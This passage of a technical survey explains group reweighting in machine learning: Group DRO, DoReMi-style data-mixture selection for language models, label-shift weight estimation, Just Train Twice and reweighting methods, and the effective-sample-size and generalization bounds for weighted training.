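A group can have a high loss because the model has underfit it, or because nothing in the input predicts its outcomes well. Group DRO raises the group's weight in either case. In the one-number example, let outcomes in B vary around their average of 1 with variance s, while every outcome in A is exactly 0. The loss on B becomes (1 − m)² + s. With s = 0.2, the worst-case solution moves from m = 0.5 to m = 0.6, which corresponds to a 60% share for B. Once s reaches 1, B has all the weight and the model predicts 1 for everyone. The loss is then 1 on both groups, and the loss on B is entirely noise.

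The algorithm can shift weight quickly. If B's loss stays 0.5 above A's, ten updates with η = 1 multiply the ratio of B's share to A's by about 148. A group with many wrong labels would gain weight in the same way.

The usual fix is to subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, compare each group's risk with the lowest risk any model in the family reaches on that group. The difference is the model's regret, or excess risk, and they minimise the largest regret over the groups. In the one-number example, this subtracts s from the loss on B and brings the solution back to m = 0.5. In their own example, one group consists of coin flips, and minimising the worst-case loss picks a model with a regret of 0.21 when 0.03 was possible. They also prove a guarantee for training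 on a limited sample, with an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows in proportion to the largest importance weight.

Minimising the largest regret can also lead to a worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show. Suppose the lowest possible losses on two groups are 0 and 0.4. A model with losses of 0.50 and 0.90 has a largest regret of 0.50, and a model with losses of 0.51 and 0.40 has a largest regret of 0.51. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the first model, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first group and is 0.50 higher on the second. This can happen when no single model comes close to the lowest possible loss on every group.

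Each group's lowest possible loss is also unknown in advance. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) estimates it by training a separate model for each group alongside the main one. Yu and colleagues estimate these losses first, then run their Group DRO algorithm on the differences between the main model's losses and the estimates, which takes nearly the same amount of computation as the original problem. Both methods assume convex losses. For a large language model, it takes less computation to train one small reference model on all the groups and use its losses instead.

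### DoReMi and the sources of training text

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and must decide how much to take from each. The sources are the groups, and their shares in training are the mixture. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) adapts Group DRO to set these shares with small models before training a large one.

DoReMi first trains a small reference model on an initial mixture. It then trains a second model of the same size, the proxy, with Group DRO. To update the shares, it uses the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word), with negative differences set to zero. Suppose the reference and proxy losses are 3.0 and 3.1 on chat logs and 1.0 and 1.5 on legal text. Plain Group DRO would raise the share of chat logs because their loss is higher, but DoReMi raises the share of legal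 text, where the proxy has more left to learn. After each update, DoReMi mixes in equal shares with a weight of 0.1%, so no source's share falls to zero. The final shares are averages over the whole run. The large model then trains in the normal way on data drawn in those proportions, and the proxy is used only to find them.

Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose the shares for a model with 8 billion, which took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with The Pile's default shares, and the model reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The gains were smaller when they used only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's loss, which supports using the difference between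 the two.

The learned shares differed greatly from the defaults. Pile-CC, a set of web pages, went from 11% to 61%, and scientific papers from ArXiv went from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model predicted text from all 22 sources better with the learned shares than with the defaults. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text, while more text from the sources in between improves its predictions on the others. Wikipedia's share also fell, from 9.2% to 7.0%, but accuracy on questions based on Wikipedia rose. The shares here are chosen to train a good model, not to match the text it will process in use.

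The result depended on the proxy. A proxy with a billion parameters gave the largest share to a different set of web pages, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture improved much less. Its average log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.54, compared with 1.40 using the smaller proxy and 1.64 using the default shares. The reference model matters too. If it learned a source badly, the excess loss on that source looks small, so the source gets little weight.

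### Learned shares compared with simple ones

Later comparisons were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of two to seven sources. They tested five ways of choosing the shares, including DoReMi and a plain search over mixtures, and none beat equal shares on all six. DoReMi improved perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three of them and worsened it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 on the others, where equal shares scored between 26 and 42. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

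Chen, Hu and colleagues trace this to an implicit assumption in DoReMi's update that training on a source reduces the loss on that source only. Their method, Aioli, measures during training how much each source helps every other and adjusts the shares accordingly. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but only by an average of 0.27 points, or roughly 1%. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) matched DoReMi in multilingual translation without proxy models by drawing rare languages more often early in training and in proportion to their size later.

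Many newer methods drop the worst-case target and look for the mixture with the best average result. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the shares, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this method for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In a test with 64 sources and billion-parameter models, their mixture did 12% better on downstream tasks than one with shares proportional to each source's size, and it matched the proportional mixture's final performance in about a third as many training steps. *Aioli* used equal shares as its baseline, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

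The fitted formula is imperfect, and the mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best billion-parameter model. Adding a penalty for moving away from proportional shares worked better, even though it worsened the predicted score. Olmix also limits how often training can repeat a scarce source.

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), models trained on two mixtures chosen using small training runs scored 56 and 58 on the CORE benchmark, compared with 53 for equal shares and 52 for the original mixture.

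### Whether the shares transfer to larger models

All these savings depend on small models being a good guide to large ones. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that small models need to rank the mixtures in the same order as large models, but don't need to predict a large model's loss exactly. The paper describes RegMix, which trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 sources. Chen, Murray and colleagues measured how well such rankings agree with those of billion-parameter models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was about 0.73 for models with a million parameters and about 0.89 or higher from 15 million upwards. They also found that the "million-parameter" models in RegMix's public code have closer to 15 million parameters, which may help explain why the method worked.

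*Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that mixtures ranked in nearly the same order for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, in a test that mixed only two sources. The order changed a good deal with the text used to evaluate the models, so a mixture that transfers across model sizes must still be chosen for a particular purpose. *MergeMix* (2026) found that shares chosen using an 8-billion-parameter model beat hand-tuned ones on a 16-billion-parameter model, though the larger model is only twice the size.

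Other studies found that the order does not always hold. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the ranking of sources by importance reversed when the amount of training data grew tenfold. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small models are unreliable guides when the goal includes mathematics and code, because they have had too little training to show any skill at either. A survey, *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), adds that shares may fail to transfer to a model with a different architecture or tokenizer.

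In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Loss fell 2.4 times as much from small to large as from small to medium for mathematics, and 4.3 times as much for knowledge. Extra capacity therefore doesn't benefit all sources equally, and the best share for each source can change as models grow.

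To fix this, they include model size in the formula that predicts loss from the shares. They fitted the formula on models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token, and used it to choose shares for a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active. Benchmark results were up to 3% better than with earlier methods, and the search took half as much compute.

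## Estimating weights when group frequencies or group labels are missing

The weight q_g/p_g depends on each group's share of the target, and applying it requires a group label on every training example. A hospital may not know what share of next month's patients will be sick, or may not have recorded which scanner produced which image. If only the target shares are missing, unlabelled data from the target are often enough to estimate them. If the group labels are missing, one has to infer which examples need more weight.

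### Target shares from a classifier's predictions

Suppose the groups are classes, with 900 healthy patients (A) and 100 sick ones (B) in the training data, and a new hospital supplies images without diagnoses. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, count how many of the new images a classifier labels sick, then correct the count for the classifier's error rates, measured on labelled data. They assume label shift, under which sick patients' images have the same distribution at both hospitals, as do healthy patients' images, so the measured error rates also apply at the new hospital.

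Say that on held-out labelled data it labels 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones sick. At the new hospital it labels 45% of all patients sick. If q_B is the true share of sick patients there, then

$$0.1\,(1-q_B) + 0.8\,q_B = 0.45$$

so q_B = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. The weights are therefore 0.556 for A and 5 for B.

With more classes there is one equation for each class the classifier can predict:

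$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j$$

Here μ_i is the share of target examples that the classifier puts in class i, and C_ij is the share of all labelled examples that belong to class j and that the classifier puts in class i. The C_ij form the confusion matrix, whose rows in the example are (0.81, 0.02) and (0.09, 0.08), and μ is (0.55, 0.45). Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by μ gives the weights.

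The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, because the equations use its measured error rates. But every class in the target must appear in training, and the matrix must be invertible, which it isn't if the classifier labels healthy and sick patients sick at the same rate. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) notes that the class shares can be uniquely determined only if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent. If the images of a third class were distributed exactly like an even mixture of healthy and sick ones, no method could separate its share from theirs.

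The same algebra works for groups other than diagnoses. For example, a classifier that guesses the make of scanner from the image would let us estimate the shares of the two makes, as long as the distribution of each make's scans doesn't change.

### When the classifier barely separates the classes

Suppose a weak classifier labels 30% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones sick. When the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50%, the share it labels sick rises only from 25.5% to 27.5%. With 1,000 target images, the 27.5% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Solving for q_B divides that error by 0.05, the difference between the classifier's two rates, so the estimated share of sick patients has a standard error of about 28 points. For the better classifier, whose rates differ by 0.7, it is about 2 points. If the weak classifier labeled 24% of the target images sick, the estimated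 share of sick patients would be −20%.

These figures are calculated as if the classifier's error rates were known exactly. If the 30% was estimated from 100 labelled sick patients, its standard error is 4.6 points, nearly as large as the five-point difference that the method relies on.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. With n labelled examples, m unlabelled target examples and k classes, with high probability and for large enough n,

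$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where c is a constant and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix can't be inverted. It is about 0.077 for the better classifier and 0.0063 for the weak one, so the weak classifier's bound is about 150 times as large. A perfect classifier would have a value of 0.1, the share of the rarer class.

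Their algorithm sets all the weights to 1 if σ_min is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it inverts the matrix and replaces any negative weight with zero, since a negative weight would reward the model for mistakes. They also suggest first testing whether the predicted shares have changed, because a correction can make the classifier worse when nothing has shifted.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replace this all-or-nothing rule with two kinds of shrinkage. They write the weights as 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and choose the θ that minimises

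$$\|\hat C\theta - \hat b\| + \Delta\,\|\theta\|$$

where b̂ is the change in the predicted shares between the labelled data and the target. When the classifier is weak, only a very large θ can account for a small change in its predictions, and the second term penalises large values. They then use the weights 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 0.5 moves the weights halfway back towards 1, from 0.556 and 5 to 0.778 and 3.

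The best λ depends on how much target data there is. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training examples in which five of the ten digits were rare, and target data in which all ten were equally common. Unweighted training was most accurate with very few target images, an intermediate λ with 10 to 500, and the full weights with more than 1,000. When the classifier used for the estimate was worse, the full weights needed more target data to be beneficial. They also caution that unweighted training sometimes beat both their estimator and the original one.

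### Maximum likelihood and confidence intervals

The main alternative to inverting the matrix uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts with the training shares as its estimate, adjusts each target example's probabilities to that estimate, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose the better classifier gives only two outputs, 0.47 for patients it labels sick and 0.024 for the rest, which are the true rates in the training data. The estimated share of sick patients goes from 0.10 to 0.23, to 0.35, and eventually to 0.5. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities, so it needs those outputs to be reasonably accurate, which matrix inversion does not. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts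 both approaches as state of the art among methods that leave the classifier unchanged.

Both approaches return a single set of weights, which can look more certain than it is. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, compute a range for each weight instead. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then find the smallest and largest values of each weight compatible with all the intervals. These ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method that carried the intervals through the matrix inversion. The ranges matter most when the shift is large. On a news dataset under extreme shifts, prediction sets (lists of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time) fell short of that target when built from a single estimate of the weights, but met it when built from the ranges.

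### Training twice

The other problem is training data without group labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a model's mistakes as a substitute for the labels, expecting that a model which relies on the background will misclassify the birds whose background doesn't match. They train a first model in the ordinary way but stop early, because a model that fits every training image makes no errors to collect. They then train a second model on all the data, with each example the first model misclassified repeated a fixed number of times.

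On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where ordinary training did worst. But only 19% of the errors came from that group, and more than half were waterbirds on water. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so they were useful too, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups among the errors matters more than the particular images.

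Based on the published figures, counting each error 100 times would make the effective training mixture roughly 48% waterbirds on water, 23% landbirds on water, 16% waterbirds on land and 13% landbirds on land. About 75% of the waterbirds and 64% of the landbirds would be on water, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data. The groups would still be unequal, but the background would only weakly predict the type of bird.

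The method still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full set, but half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

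### A separate weight for each example

Two newer methods use the validation labels to calculate the weights themselves, and give each training example its own weight.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, ask how a slightly larger weight on one example would change the trained model's loss on each group. An influence function estimates this without retraining:

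$$\text{influence of example } i \text{ on group } g \;=\; -\,\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇L_g is the gradient of the group's loss on labelled data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The earlier model predicts one number for everyone, and outcomes are 0 in A and 1 in B. If the model currently predicts 0.1, an example from B has an influence of −1.62 on B's loss, and an example from A has an influence of +0.18. More weight on B's examples would therefore lower B's loss, and more weight on A's would raise it.

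H is far too large to invert for a whole network, so Qiao and colleagues adjust only the last layer. They set aside part of the training data, such as a tenth, and train the network on the rest. They then repeat three steps on the part they set aside: fit the last layer with the current weights, compute each example's influence on every group, and change the weights to help the groups with high losses. They compute the group losses on half of the group-labelled validation set and use the other half to choose the final model. Using the same examples for both led to overfitting.

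*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents POTER, a method that estimates weights without first training a preliminary model on the task. POTER compares the training data with a reference set made mainly of validation examples from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for moving an example depends on how far it moves. POTER measures distance between the features that a pretrained network extracts from the images, and it lets examples move only within their own class. The solution includes a number f_i for each training example, which measures how much the total penalty would rise if that example counted for more. The example's weight is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ),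 where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. The model is then trained as usual with these weights.

These are the worst-group accuracies on test data. CivilComments consists of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by label and by the identities they mention.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
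| ERM | None for training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Influence functions | Validation set, for weights and tuning | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Optimal transport (POTER) | Validation set, for weights and tuning | 90.9% | 90.4% | Not tested | 71.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

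The ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO figures come from Liu and colleagues. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the ERM baseline for Waterbirds ranges from 62.6% to 74.9% across the three papers. Still, the two newer methods roughly match Group DRO without group labels on the training set.

Their advantage is clearer when some training labels are wrong, because wrong labels mislead methods that give more weight to high losses. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped at random, worst-group accuracy was 52.2% for Group DRO and 85.3% for POTER. If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", POTER gives it a low weight because it still looks unlike the reference waterbirds. The influence-function method also lost little accuracy when up to 40% of the labels in the set-aside data were wrong. Both methods relied on clean labels in the validation set, and the POTER paper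 leaves open what happens when a group is missing from that set.

### What a mistake in the weights does

If the training shares are right but the target shares are wrong, the effective training mixture equals the wrong target. Suppose someone sets B's target share at 0.3 when it is really 0.5. The weights are 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for B, the same weights that shrinking halfway gives. The 900 examples from A count as 700 and the 100 from B count as 300, so the model trains for a population that is 70% A and 30% B.

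The mistake does not change which of the original two candidate models training picks, because the mistaken share of 0.3 is still above the one-sixth share at which they tie. It matters if there is a third candidate with losses of 0.10 on A and 0.60 on B. The third candidate's weighted loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the better of the other two. Training therefore picks it, although its loss in use will be 0.35 and the other model's would be 0.30.

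For a model that adjusts smoothly, correcting part of the error in the share removes a larger fraction of the avoidable loss, because the extra loss grows with the square of the error. The one-number model predicts 0.3 under these weights, and its squared error at equal shares is 0.29, compared with 0.41 without weights and 0.25 with the right ones. Correcting half of the error in the share therefore removes three-quarters of the avoidable loss.

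When group labels are guessed, wrongly adding members of a common group to a rare one can do more damage than missing some of the rare group's members. Suppose a dataset has 900 examples from A and 100 from B, and the target is equal shares. Mislabeling 20 of the B examples as A gives weights of 0.543 for A and 6.25 for B, and B's true share of the effective mixture is 51%, close to the intended 50%. Mislabeling 90 of the A examples as B instead gives the recorded group B 190 members and a weight of 2.63, so the real B makes up only 26% of the mixture.

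Weights based on coarse labels can also work almost as well as weights based on fine ones. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed training images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, to distort the shares of 33 broad categories such as "bird". They then measured how often a simple classifier's five best guesses were all wrong. This error was 13.0% without weights, 12.0% with weights for the 33 categories and 11.9% with weights for all 1,000 classes. Training on the full data gave 10.2%, so even the weights for all 1,000 classes recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by removing images.

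### Changes inside a group

All these methods assume that the data within each group stay the same between training and test. If they change, no estimate of the group weights can correct for it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, showed this by keeping, among CelebA's blond men, only those without glasses in the training set and only those with glasses in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8%, from 89.3% on the original data.

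Their remedy changes the examples as well as the weights. During training, it shifts each example's internal representation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and allows larger shifts in smaller groups. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, still well below the original level. Some other changes within a group do less damage. Group DRO still reached 91.7% when they trained on waterfowl on land and tested on seabirds on land.

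Vogel and colleagues show that if the data inside a group change, the correct weight is the usual ratio of shares multiplied by the ratio of the new density to the old one at each input. Because this weight depends on the input, a single number per group can't express it. If no blond men in the training data wear glasses, the density ratio is undefined for photographs of blond men with glasses. If some do, one can make them a separate group and weight it as usual.

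A change inside a group also distorts estimates of the target shares. Suppose half the patients are sick, but a new sensor makes the better classifier label only 60% of sick patients sick, instead of 80%. The classifier then labels 35% of all patients sick, and the old equation gives a share of 0.25/0.7, or about 36%. This estimate looks plausible, and nothing in the equation shows that it is wrong.

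Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no labels from the target. If the assumption holds, the weighted training data should resemble the target data in every feature of the input, not just in the classifier's predictions. Suppose average brightness was 0.4 for healthy patients' images and 0.6 for sick patients' images, and the new sensor raises the average for sick patients to 0.7. If the estimated share of sick patients is 36%, the weighted training average is 0.47, but the average at the new hospital is 0.55. If brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, sampling error with 1,000 new images would explain a gap of only about 0.01, so something within the classes must have changed. To compare many features at once, they propose a kernel two-sample test.

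Passing this check doesn't prove that the groups are stable, since the change may be in a feature that the test doesn't measure. If the groups are scanners, the link between image and diagnosis could also change while the images stay the same, and only labelled target data would reveal it. Even a few dozen new diagnoses per scanner are enough to compare the model's loss on old and new cases directly. When diagnoses arrive one at a time, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) provides a test that can be run after each one to check whether the outcomes so far support the proposed correction, without fixing the sample size in advance.

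More data makes the estimated weights more precise but doesn't correct for changes within a group. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove an error bound with a separate term for such changes. This term doesn't shrink as the samples grow, and it is twice as large with full weights as with none. Li and colleagues saw the problem in driving photographs when the source was Singapore and the target was Boston. Even with the true class weights, prediction sets meant to contain the right label 90% of the time did so less often. Sets built from their ranges of weights did reach 90% because the width of the ranges compensated for some of the other differences between the cities, but this protection weakens as more data narrows the ranges.

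## The loss of precision from unequal weights

Even correct weights can make training less reliable, because they make the objective depend on fewer examples. In the running example, half of the weighted loss comes from the 100 examples in B. If those scans happen to be unusual, the objective will be inaccurate, and training may pick the wrong model.

### The variance of a weighted average

Take a model that someone chose without looking at the data. Its weighted training loss is the sum over groups of q_g times the group's average loss. Let σ_g² be the variance of the model's loss within group g, meaning how much the loss differs from one example in the group to the next. The average of n_g independent losses has variance σ_g²/n_g. Multiplying that average by q_g multiplies its variance by q_g², and the variances of independent terms add up, so

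$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_g q_g \hat R_g\Big) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{q_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

If the losses have the same variance σ² in both groups, A contributes 0.25σ²/900 ≈ 0.00028σ² to the variance of the objective, and B contributes 0.25σ²/100 = 0.0025σ². B therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, although it makes up a tenth of the data and half of the objective.

This noise can change which model training picks. The choice between the two original candidates depends on the weighted average of the differences between their losses on each example, and the same formula gives the standard error of that average. On equal shares of A and B, the second model's loss is lower by 0.20 on average. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 900 examples from A and 100 from B, the standard error is 0.053, so training almost always picks the second model. With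 only 90 and 10, the standard error is 0.167, and training picks the worse model about 12% of the time. If the 100 examples had come equally from both groups, that would fall to about 2%.

### Effective sample size

When every group has the same loss variance, the formula simplifies. Writing n_g as n times p_g gives

$$\mathrm{Var} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{p_g}$$

A sample of the same size that already had the target proportions would need no weights, and its average loss would have variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of such examples that would give the same precision as the weighted sample:

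$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/p_g}$$

In the running example, the sum is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, so the 1,000 weighted examples give as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. The sum equals 1 when the training and target mixtures match and is larger otherwise. On Waterbirds, giving the four groups equal shares reduces the precision of the 4,795 training images to that of about 650, and the 56 images of waterbirds on land contribute 73% of the variance.

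The effective sample size is never more than n_g/q_g² for any group g, however much data the other groups have. For B this limit is 100/0.25 = 400, so a million more examples from A would raise the effective sample size only from 360 to just under 400.

The weights alone give the same number. Divide the square of their sum by the sum of their squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

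With weights of 0.556 and 5, the ratio is 1,000² divided by 2,778, which is again 360. Weights of 1 and 9 give the same result because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ratio.

Survey statisticians do this calculation with the design effect, which *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* (Kalton, Brick and Lê) defines as the variance of a statistic under the actual sampling design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) discusses Leslie Kish's simple approximation for unequal weights, in which weighting increases the variance of the statistic by a proportion equal to the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). In the running example, the weights have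 a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.78, so the variance of the statistic rises by 178% and the design effect is 2.78. Dividing 1,000 by 2.78 gives about 360.

Kish's approximation assumes that the quantity being averaged has about the same variance in every group, but a model's losses often don't. If their standard deviation is 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, the 1,000 examples give only as much precision as 243 drawn half from each group. If it is 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B, they give as much as 692. A model that does badly on a rare group will often have more variable losses there too, so Kish's figure of 360 may well be too high. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* also warns that Kish's measure does not depend on which variable is being estimated. Two models can likewise have different effective sample sizes on the same weighted data.

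The formula also ignores the bias that weighting removes, as Little and Vartivarian point out, because it measures only variance. The unweighted average is more precise, but for the first candidate model it estimates a loss of 0.26, when the loss in use will be 0.50. Weights that only partly correct the mixture can give a smaller total error than either full correction or no weighting. Unequal weights also add noise to the gradient of each minibatch.

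### Guarantees for a trained model

The variance formula applies to a model fixed in advance, but training picks a model because its loss on these particular examples is low. Learning theory therefore bounds the error for all candidate models at once, so the bound holds for whichever one training picks.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived such limits for weighted training. They assume that the right weights are known, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the examples are independent draws from the training distribution. If there are N candidate models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

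$$R_q(f) \;\le\; \hat R_w(f) + \sqrt{\frac{2D\,(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})}{n}} + \frac{2\,w_{\max}(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})}{3n}$$

Here R_q is the expected loss under the target mixture, R̂_w is the weighted training loss, w_max is the largest weight, and D is the second moment of the weights, meaning the average squared weight in the training distribution. With groups,

$$D \;=\; \sum_g p_g w_g^2 \;=\; \sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{p_g}$$

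so D/n is one divided by the effective sample size. The first error term therefore shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size instead of the actual one. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the target loss to exceed the weighted training loss by 0.27 in the running example. For 1,000 examples that needed no weights, it would allow 0.15.

A simpler bound uses only the largest weight. For a single model, it gives the same limit as n/w_max² equally weighted examples would, which is 1,000/25 = 40 in the running example, far fewer than 360. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains that the second moment is the better measure because very large weights do little harm if the examples that carry them are rare enough. Suppose a third group made up 0.01% of the training data and 0.1% of the target. Its weight would be 10,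 twice that of B, but it would add only 0.01 to D, compared with 2.5 for B.

With groups, the weights are always finite as long as every target group appears in training. When the weights are ratios of continuous densities, they can grow without limit. For that case, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite second moment:

$$R_q(f) \;\le\; \hat R_w(f) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{D}\left(\frac{d\,\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

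where d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The error shrinks a little more slowly than in the first bound, with the power 3/8 of the sample size instead of 1/2.

They illustrate the role of the weights' second moment with a simulation in which the training points come from narrower bell curves than the target points. When the standard deviation in training was 0.3 times that of the target, the second moment was infinite, and the weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. A handful of training points far from the centre got most of the weight and largely determined which classifier was chosen. When the ratio was 0.75, the second moment was finite, and the error fell fairly quickly.

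Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If one candidate has a loss of 1 on every example, then for large enough samples there is a fixed positive probability that some candidate's weighted loss will be off by at least √((D − 1)/(4n)). In the running example this bound is 0.021, but the guaranteed probability is only about 0.1%. The result also depends on group sizes varying randomly between samples. If the weights use the groups' actual shares of the sample, they average exactly 1, so the candidate with a loss of 1 on every example has a weighted loss of 1 and no error.

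### The bound for groups

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, prove a bound directly for groups. In federated learning, a central model learns from data on many phones or other devices, and each device or cluster of devices can be a group. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and M and the target mixture is fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

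$$R_q(f) \;\le\; \hat R_w(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + M\sqrt{\frac{s\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}, \qquad s = \sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{p_g}$$

Mohri and colleagues call s the skewness. They define it as one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two mixtures, a standard measure of how much the mixtures differ. The later paper *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) writes s directly as the sum above.

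Replacing one example from group g with another can change the weighted average by at most M·q_g/n_g, which is 0.005M for an example from B and about 0.0006M for one from A. The squares come from the proof, where the last term of the bound depends on the sum of the squares of these maximum changes over all the examples. That sum is M²/n_eff.

The other new term, ℜ, is the weighted Rademacher complexity of the family of models. To calculate it, give every training example a random sign, plus or minus, and find the model whose weighted losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average strength of that match over many random draws, so it is high for families that can fit pure noise. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the results imply that

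$$2\,\mathfrak{R} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(en/d)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For d = 10, this limit is 0.56 in the running example and 0.33 for 1,000 examples that need no weights. Even for such a simple family, then, the guarantee is loose.

The theorem also covers targets that could be any mixture of the groups, as in Group DRO. The skewness is then one divided by the smallest group's share. In the running example, the skewness is 10, so the effective sample size is 100. The size of the smallest group therefore limits the guarantee, and Mohri and colleagues recommend merging very small groups into larger ones. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (2024) reuses the bound for a different fairness objective and finds that the bound gets looser as the set of possible mixtures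 grows.

These bounds limit the gap between training loss and target loss for every model in a family. Most models may be far below the limit, so the bounds do not predict how a particular network will perform. A network that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1/2 for error-counting losses. The term 2ℜ is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% with or without weights. A looser bound also does not show that weighted training does worse than ERM, because the bound for ERM applies to the training mixture, which may not be the mixture that matters.

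Stronger assumptions give a more direct result. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, assume a convex loss and a penalty that strongly discourages large parameters. The trained model's expected loss on the weighted mixture then exceeds that of the best penalised model by at most

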